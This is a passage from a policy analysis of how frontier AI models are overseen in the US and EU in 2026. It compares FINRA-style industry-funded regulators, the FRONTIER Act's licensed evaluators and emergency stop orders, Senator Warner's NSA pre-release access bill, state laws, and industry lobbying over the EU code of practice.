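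This history makes it plausible that hostility influenced the export controls. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, yet faced no controls, also supports that explanation. But other evidence suggests that officials were worried about the technology. They slowed the release of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon. They let Fable return after 18 days, which would be a short time if the controls were meant as punishment. And Anthropic had itself said publicly that Mythos was dangerous. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the controls were "lawfare against Anthropic" or "extreme national-security hawkery".

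Because the standard is unpublished, observers cannot rule out either explanation. With public criteria, they could have checked whether Fable failed a test that GPT-5.5 passed. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a new model, or blocks a company that competes with one his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but no public rule would prevent such abuses.

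### CAISI and the White House

CAISI, the government's main civilian tester, has also lost some of its independence from politicians and has had no stable leadership. In April the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher to run it and dropped him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Meanwhile, the administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

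In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

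Some people think the change could help CAISI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and less than 1 percent of what the FDA's drug review programme spends. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry, or exaggerate findings about a company the president dislikes.

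Regular publication would make either kind of interference easier to notice, but CAISI has stopped releasing its research. In August, Congress began asking why. On CAISI's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the latest assessment listed is of GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The government has not published its evaluations of Fable or GPT-5.6.

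## The proposal for an industry-funded AI regulator modelled on FINRA

AI companies complained that the federal government's handling of new models was unpredictable, and in July 2026 the Trump administration considered creating a separate regulator with a large role for industry. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules, under government supervision, for the industry that funds it.

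### How FINRA regulates brokers

Every brokerage firm in the United States has to join FINRA before it can trade securities. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that FINRA has more than 3,000 members. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of its supervisor, the SEC. FINRA keeps the money from fines separate and restricts its use (FINRA, 2026), so it has less reason to punish firms just to raise revenue.

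FINRA's board has 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and a seat for the chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage. The board itself appoints them from candidates its nominating committee puts forward.

FINRA drafts its own rules, but the SEC can reject or rewrite them. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months.

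If FINRA finds that a firm has cheated its customers, it can fine the firm, make it repay them, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

The SEC used to have less control. The Cato Institute recounts that William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after self-regulation had proved inadequate in several respects, Congress required the SEC to review more rules and disciplinary decisions.

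### The AI versions

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI equivalent of FINRA in April 2026. He argued that competition pushes developers to cut back on safety, because a company that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers. Compulsory membership would hold every developer to the same rules, and Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on those rules.

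Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June policy paper and called its version a "FARO". *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google proposed that the rules also cover foreign models. Each country would eventually test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more detailed plan on July 14. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably. Three days later Bloomberg reported, in a story that Claims Journal also carried, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal.

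| Plan | Who pays? | Who sits on the board? | Who writes the tests? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | AI developers | One representative of each developer, plus independent directors | The private body, with help from developers' staff | The private body, under a federal agency with the final say |
| Hassabis, July | Leading AI developers | Independent experts, open-source representatives and presumably developers | The private body, with government help on national security | Nobody at first, but passing the tests could later become compulsory |
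| Treasury, July | Undecided | Not reported | AI and Wall Street firms would jointly set safety standards, but the tests were undecided | Not reported, though the body would answer to the SEC |
| Thomas, late July | Companies that provide computing power | Independent governors, who outnumber those elected by developers | The private body's technical staff, with federal approval of the rules | The private body before release, and mainly the federal agency afterwards |

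Thomas gives the clearest account of how a refusal would work. If a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further safety tests before releasing it. If the results were inadequate, the private body could require better safeguards or block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the body could fine the developer and suspend the model.

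Under Hassabis's plan, developers would initially volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, so the plan would not begin as premarket approval. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but called for a clear timetable for making it compulsory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

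### The stalled executive order

The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that administration officials had circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also described the plan as reportedly stalled.

In mid-September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At that point, the Treasury version of the proposal was a body reporting to a Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Two weeks later, the leading developers signed the voluntary White House accord.

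Even a signed order could have created only part of the system. Thomas says Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Without such a law, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models that did not meet the agreement's standards.

### FINRA's record of independence

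In 1996 the SEC found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). It also found that NASD had not adequately investigated breaches of some of its rules or enforced those rules. These findings come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, since they include industry influence and weaker enforcement. The SEC ordered 14 changes, including independent public representation in NASD's governance.

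FINRA now wants to undo part of that reform. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November to let industry governors outnumber public ones. Public governors' share of those seats would fall from 55 percent to between 42 and 47 percent. Industry members could also form a majority on the nominating committee, which would give them more influence over who fills the public seats.

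FINRA argues that it no longer needs a public majority on its board because NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed a major conflict of interest. It also says that professional staff make the enforcement decisions and that the SEC still supervises it. But FINRA's proposal shows that a public majority can be temporary. Congress could protect a public majority at an AI regulator by writing it into law.

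Critics also accuse FINRA of being too lenient. Kahn quotes its former enforcement chief Brad Bennett as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully. He also cites SLCG Economic Consulting's analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA did not use the label in the first year, although SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has a commercial interest in disputes with brokers. It also used only public information, so FINRA may have known of reasons not to apply the label.

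PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors, argues in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry exerts substantial control over FINRA despite its public governors. A rule against business ties can't stop a governor from sharing the industry's outlook.

In FINRA's favour, Thomas notes that the SEC has repeatedly compared self-regulation with other arrangements and concluded that the expertise, flexibility and lower cost of self-regulation outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC's judgement deserves some weight because it sees FINRA's work closely, but it is not neutral, since it would have to do much more work itself if it abolished FINRA. FINRA has also made changes after failures, such as creating a whistleblower office after Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. This evidence does not show whether a government agency would have policed the same brokers better.

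### Can a private body block a release?

Under the Constitution's private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private organisation help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. Keeping an AI model off the market could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably look closely at who held that power.

Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, tested this limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled early in the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have effectively put Alpine out of the securities business, so a later appeal might have come too late to save it.

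FINRA then changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Its author, Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy, concludes that thorough federal review can make private regulation constitutional if the review happens before a serious penalty takes effect. He would let a private body test AI models and recommend action but leave the decision on release to a federal agency.

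Federal review would be harder to time for premarket approval than for expulsion. Alpine could keep trading while the SEC considered its case, but a developer awaiting approval would have to keep its model off the market. A slow review could therefore cause much of the same harm as a refusal. The Cato Institute recommends fixed deadlines for the agency and a law specifying whether a developer can release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

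Federal supervision may not answer a second objection. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for officials who exercise significant executive power. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts accepted it, an AI regulator might need government appointees to run examinations and enforcement as well as to review the results.

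Supervision also makes political control easier. Thomas hopes that a private board would be independent because the president could not dismiss its members. But under his plan, a federal agency would approve the board's rules and budget and could veto new members. Gadinis points out that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the head of that agency. A president who could not dismiss the board might still be able to block its rules or restrict its funding through the agency.

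The supervising agency could also have very few decision-makers. The SEC's *Commission Quorum Requirement* allows one commissioner to decide a matter alone if the others are disqualified from it. An AI law could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes.

The Cato Institute would split the job between several private bodies, each supervised by a federal agency that already works on the risk in question. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cyberattacks, and the health department might supervise another for biological risks. The federal agencies would keep the power to block a model. This arrangement would limit each private body's power, but a model with several dangerous abilities might need several reviews. Developers could also choose the most lenient body unless the government set a common minimum standard.

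### Separating industry money from safety tests

The Council on Foreign Relations published an alternative that would keep industry money away from the most sensitive decisions. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose dividing the work into three parts:

- Only non-industry money would pay for the specifications that define what counts as safe and adequately tested.
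- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering group MLCommons, so that different evaluators could produce comparable results.
- Organisations with a record of public-interest work would test the models. RAND, for example, could contribute its experience of classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

The companies would commit to several years of funding and to providing access to their models, including those they use only internally. Both commitments would be in the same agreement so that the companies could not quietly withdraw either. Evaluators would publish unclassified ratings, give developers confidential findings and keep dangerous details classified.

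Under this arrangement, a developer could pay for the computers without deciding what the tests measured or who ran them. That addresses more of the conflict of interest than adding public governors to an industry-funded board. But Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a source for the non-industry money or say who could refuse a release. Their plan would need a separate authority to approve releases, and the evaluators would also need protection from political pressure.

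They also warn that the science of testing frontier models is immature. An early approval should therefore give only provisional confidence that a model is safe, and developers should have to keep monitoring their models after release.

The history of international accounting standards offers some evidence that a standards body can become more independent of its funders. Gadinis explains that the accounting profession set up the first board in 1973, and that it operated as a club until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The example is encouraging for an industry-funded body that would write AI tests, but the accounting board does not decide whether a particular product can go on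 sale.

### Speed and expertise against capture

An industry-funded body could hire people the government can't afford. Thomas puts the annual cost of a top AI engineer at about $1 million, so CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for ten. A private body could also update a test without waiting for a new law, which matters when models improve within months.

Congress could give a federal agency some of the same advantages. Drug companies' user fees already pay for FDA reviewers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has funding outside the annual budget. Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory combine these features, but doubts it would ever approve million-dollar government salaries.

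A few companies could have far more influence over an AI regulator than any brokerage has over FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,200 members, so each provides about 0.03 percent of its budget on average. If five AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would provide 20 percent. A developer could threaten the regulator if it were able to withhold its payment.

A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Thomas would spread the cost by charging computing providers instead of developers, and would set upper and lower limits on the levy in law. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models, so some of the same companies would still supply much of the money.

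Payment is only one way developers could influence a regulator. In the Gujarat experiment, plants lost control over both their auditors' pay and who audited them. An AI regulator could remove developers' control over pay but still give them board seats and a role in choosing its other governors. Under Thomas's plan, even an independent candidate would need the support of most industry governors. If there were six industry governors, three could block a candidate they considered too strict.

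Thomas expects competition to help, because each developer would want the regulator to examine its rivals. That may encourage enforcement of existing rules, but all the developers could still prefer easier tests. One advantage of a small membership is that the supervising agency could watch a dozen companies more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Such a body would be well suited to running tests, which require expertise that industry money can buy. Deciding how much risk the public should accept doesn't require engineers with million-dollar salaries, and developers have a direct financial interest in the decision. A public authority could set the pass marks and make the final decision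 without much delay if it had a firm deadline and enough technical staff to question the test results.

Hoefer would also end any compulsory system after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. This would let legislators close a body that had become a cartel, but it would also give the companies a regular chance to bargain for weaker rules, particularly if the government had come to depend on the body's testers.

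## Bills in Congress: government access, licensed evaluators and stop orders

The two most detailed bills in Congress on federal oversight of frontier models are the FRONTIER Act in the House and the Secure A.I. Development Act in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators and let the government stop a dangerous model. The Secure A.I. Development Act would give the National Security Agency (NSA) early access to new models. Neither bill would require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

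By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither bill. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

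The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
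| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

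A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A developer that had spent $10 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no auditor or evaluator.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover those models.

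### Licensed evaluators and their conflicts of interest

The bill calls the licensed evaluators independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models it used only internally. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

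The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. Refusing access or failing to respond could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but doesn't itself order developers to carry out the recommendations.

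To get a licence, an IVO would have to:

- show that it was independent of the AI industry;
- report its sources of funding and revenue;
- check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest;
- submit its testing methods for approval.

The lead assessor would also certify in each report that the IVO had no conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give evaluators a strong reason not to approve weak safeguards.

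The bill leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to the Under Secretary. For the compliance auditors that large developers hire every year, it specifies that auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other and that the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The bill has no equivalent rule for IVOs and no waiting period before an evaluator or official can take a job with a developer, although the Under Secretary could add both for evaluators.

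The July text's bigger weakness is that each developer would choose its own IVO, giving evaluators the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

Trahan has since proposed changing this. On November 19 she released a summary of an updated bill and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions include provisions that would guarantee access and have the government assign evaluators. The July text already entitled IVOs to "timely access" but also let developers impose security rules on them, which a reluctant company could use to slow an assessment.

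Assigning IVOs to developers would stop developers from choosing their own, though Gujarat's reform also depended on fixed pay and re-checks. Under the July text, the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is a form of re-check. But the text doesn't require a minimum number of such assessments, so an official who wanted to spare the industry could order none.

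Congress's audit office, GAO, would report every year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand, and what threatened their independence. GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so the president would have less influence over these reports than over the Under Secretary's. But GAO could only recommend changes.

The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Under this rule, the women who won damages from TÜV Rheinland over faulty breast implants would probably have lost. The protection may persuade small organisations to become evaluators, but it makes losing a licence the main penalty for careless work.

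### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

IVOs would judge a developer's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the size and probability of both. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, certain crimes the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control over the model.

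This test could be easy to pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model could easily bring larger benefits. The model would then pass even if the developer could halve the danger with another inexpensive safeguard, because the test compares only total benefits with total risk. If the evaluator put the chance at 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model might fail.

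FDA officials also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trial results and make the decision themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would first apply its own framework and decide whether to release the model. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to leaving this decision to companies that have a strong incentive to release risky systems. ARI also credits the sponsors for letting the government halt a release through emergency orders.

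### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. An order would go through several stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
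2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. If the Secretary has not issued a final order within seven days of that decision, the provisional order lapses.
4. The Secretary can issue a final order, with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.

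At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, so the burden of proof would be on the government. But the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary had chosen, would also decide whether the government had met that burden.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge could set it aside if it was unlawful or arbitrary, but it would normally stay in force during the case. Before the final order, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

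Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used a brief export-control letter to restrict Fable for that reason. Anthropic would have been entitled to the government's evidence and a hearing. Officials might still have avoided the bill's limits by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology from foreign rivals.

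The procedure makes political control easier to detect, but it doesn't make the decision-maker independent. The president can dismiss the Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and could overrule the Under Secretary's advice. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, and Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid combining promotion and regulation in one agency.

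### Warner's bill: early access and a risk board

The *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model for testing at least 21 days before releasing it. The access would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it. Developers would also have to add the model to a government registry.

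The NSA would use its tests to give the developer security guidance, which the bill describes as voluntary. A developer that handed over its model on time could release it after 21 days, whatever the testers found. The bill has no rule on changes to the model during those 21 days, so the public version might differ from the one the NSA tested.

A developer that failed to provide access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which a company with billions in revenue might accept as a business expense.

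Warner's bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health or safety. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would develop the evaluations that determine which abilities meet this definition. Five government agencies and departments would choose some of the members, and the Secretary of Commerce would appoint outside experts, including some affiliated with AI developers. The bill doesn't limit how many members can be affiliated with developers, and those members could vote.

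Board members would have to publicly disclose their relevant financial and employment ties. They could not take part in deliberations or votes from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit". The board would have to remove anyone who broke the conflict-of-interest policy.

These recusal rules are poorly suited to the board's main job, which would be to set a general threshold. They would work well for votes on individual models, since an OpenAI employee would clearly have to sit out a vote on an OpenAI product. But if the board set the threshold too high, every leading developer would avoid the access rule. A broad reading of the recusal rule would therefore exclude all the company-affiliated members from the board's most important decision, while a narrow one would let them vote on whether their own employers were covered. Congress could avoid the problem by making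 company-affiliated members nonvoting, as the FDA does with its committees' industry representatives.

### One model under both bills

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on day 30, and the model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The table describes a case where both systems are fully running.

| Day | Secure A.I. Development Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
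| 9 | The developer gives the NSA access, 21 days before release. | The developer's IVO already has access and is assessing its safeguards. |
| 20 | NSA testers find the danger and recommend stronger safeguards. | The IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. |
| 23 | The developer decides not to follow the advice. | The IVO's 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce run out. The Secretary tells the developer to fix the problem. |
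| 28 | The developer registers the model. | The developer has not fixed the problem, so the Secretary issues a provisional order blocking the release. |
| 30 | The developer releases the model legally. | The model stays off the market. |
| 33 | The model remains on sale. | The developer asks for a hearing. |
| 63 | The model remains on sale. | The Secretary's deadline to decide arrives, and the Secretary upholds the order. |
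| 68 | The model remains on sale. | The Secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would lapse. The developer can now go to court. |
| 158 | The model remains on sale. | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it. |

Only the FRONTIER Act contains a real veto, and it belongs to the Secretary, not the IVO. If the Secretary had ignored the warning on day 23, or if the evidence had been too weak to support an order, the developer could have released the model on day 30 under either bill. An approval rule would have kept the model off the market.

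### Other federal proposals

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and ban the release of advanced models whose developers did not take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would meet half of Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation by making testing compulsory. But it sets no score that a model must reach, so a developer could comply by cooperating with the programme.

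A later bill would have created an AI Safety Board and set a 45-day access period, more than twice as long as Warner's. Opponents blocked it on September 29, 2026, the same day Trump and six companies announced their voluntary accord. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Whether it would amount to premarket approval will depend on the final text, particularly on who has to prove what before a release.

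A draft by Senate leaders could come closer to a premarket approval system. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

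As of mid-September, they had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing. Until they publish a text, nobody can tell whether a developer would need government approval to release a model or could release it unless officials objected.

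### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires approval before release. California's law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the thresholds for these risks as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, close to those in the FRONTIER Act.

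New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for incident reports but also protects whistleblowers. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster reported in July. An auditor in Illinois could criticise a developer's safety practices, but the law does not make any official responsible for approving new models.

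### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that it causes delays. Trahan says in her office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* that the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, says it focuses on a handful of companies and spares smaller ones unnecessary red tape.

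This reply is convincing for ordinary releases, which need no permission under the bill. It is weaker for emergency orders, because a mistaken order could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a court could consider most objections. That is a substantial loss for a product that soon goes out of date. Warner's 21 days could overlap with a developer's own final tests, so his bill might cause little extra delay.

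Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has caused more opposition. The June draft would have overridden state laws specifically regulating AI model development, but only for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

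The FRONTIER Act narrows preemption to state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the change in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the new clause has no expiry date. It would also stop states from requiring outside premarket approval of a model's catastrophic-risk safeguards, and the bill would not create a federal version of that requirement.

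ARI's main concern is timing, because preemption would begin at once while a market for private evaluators would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this concern. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers need not retain an IVO until a year after the first suitable one gets its licence. Even if everything went to plan, this requirement would start about 18 months after the bill became law. Developers also would not have to publish their federal safety frameworks for the first year. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI proposes that the government do the checking itself until a private market exists. Congress could also delay preemption until the federal duties take effect.

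It is also unclear from the bill's wording which state laws it would override. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", which could be read as sparing existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The sponsors argue that developers need one national standard instead of differing state rules. State attorneys general who opted in could still receive safety reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

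Critics also object that the bill leaves too much to the judgement of companies and officials. Developers decide whether to release a model, and the Under Secretary writes most of the detailed rules. The July text provides no general budget for this work, although the June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. An official with too few staff would have to rely heavily on developers and IVOs for information.

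ARI also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets the public report safety incidents confidentially, and employees could use that system, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for doing so. Boeing's certification staff had similar worries about speaking up.

Obernolte says the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". The emergency procedure fits that description, with its deadlines, written reasons and court review, but the benefit test and the conflict-of-interest rules for evaluators fit it less well because the Under Secretary would have to fill in the details. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, accepts that the bill is imperfect and calls it "only the first step", but argues that Congress needs something it can pass.

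## How AI companies have influenced AI rules so far

The European Union already has rules for frontier models, while Congress is still debating its bills. The EU let the companies that build these models help work out the details, and the drafting process left a fairly good record of what the companies asked for and what they got.

That record needs careful reading because companies can influence rules to different degrees. A company may have better access to officials than other people do. It may also try to change a rule, with or without success. Its influence can be regulatory capture only if it changes the outcome and the change harms the public interest.

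### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks".

The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises these developers. The developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to an authority to stop a model than to a requirement that it be approved before release.

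The EU AI Act states companies' duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

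### Who had access to the drafters

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 people attended the online launch in September 2024. According to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment at working group meetings or in writing. The Commission says the experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone.

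Model developers also got private workshops with the experts in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the workshops were held because the code mainly addresses developers, and it promises to share minutes with all participants.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting in early 2025 using confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that American companies made up nearly half of the organisations on the workshop invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend the workshops, and sources said they never received the minutes. At their own meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute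 themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

According to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. Google had complained, correctly, in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. But a developer could question the drafters directly, while a writers' association could not. The Commission's own announcements show that access was unequal. Whether it was unfair is a matter of judgement, because drafters need to learn from developers what is technically possible.

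Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, allege that near the end of the drafting process, a few leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and were the only participants to see the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior European Commission official, so he may well have known this, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no evidence for the claim.

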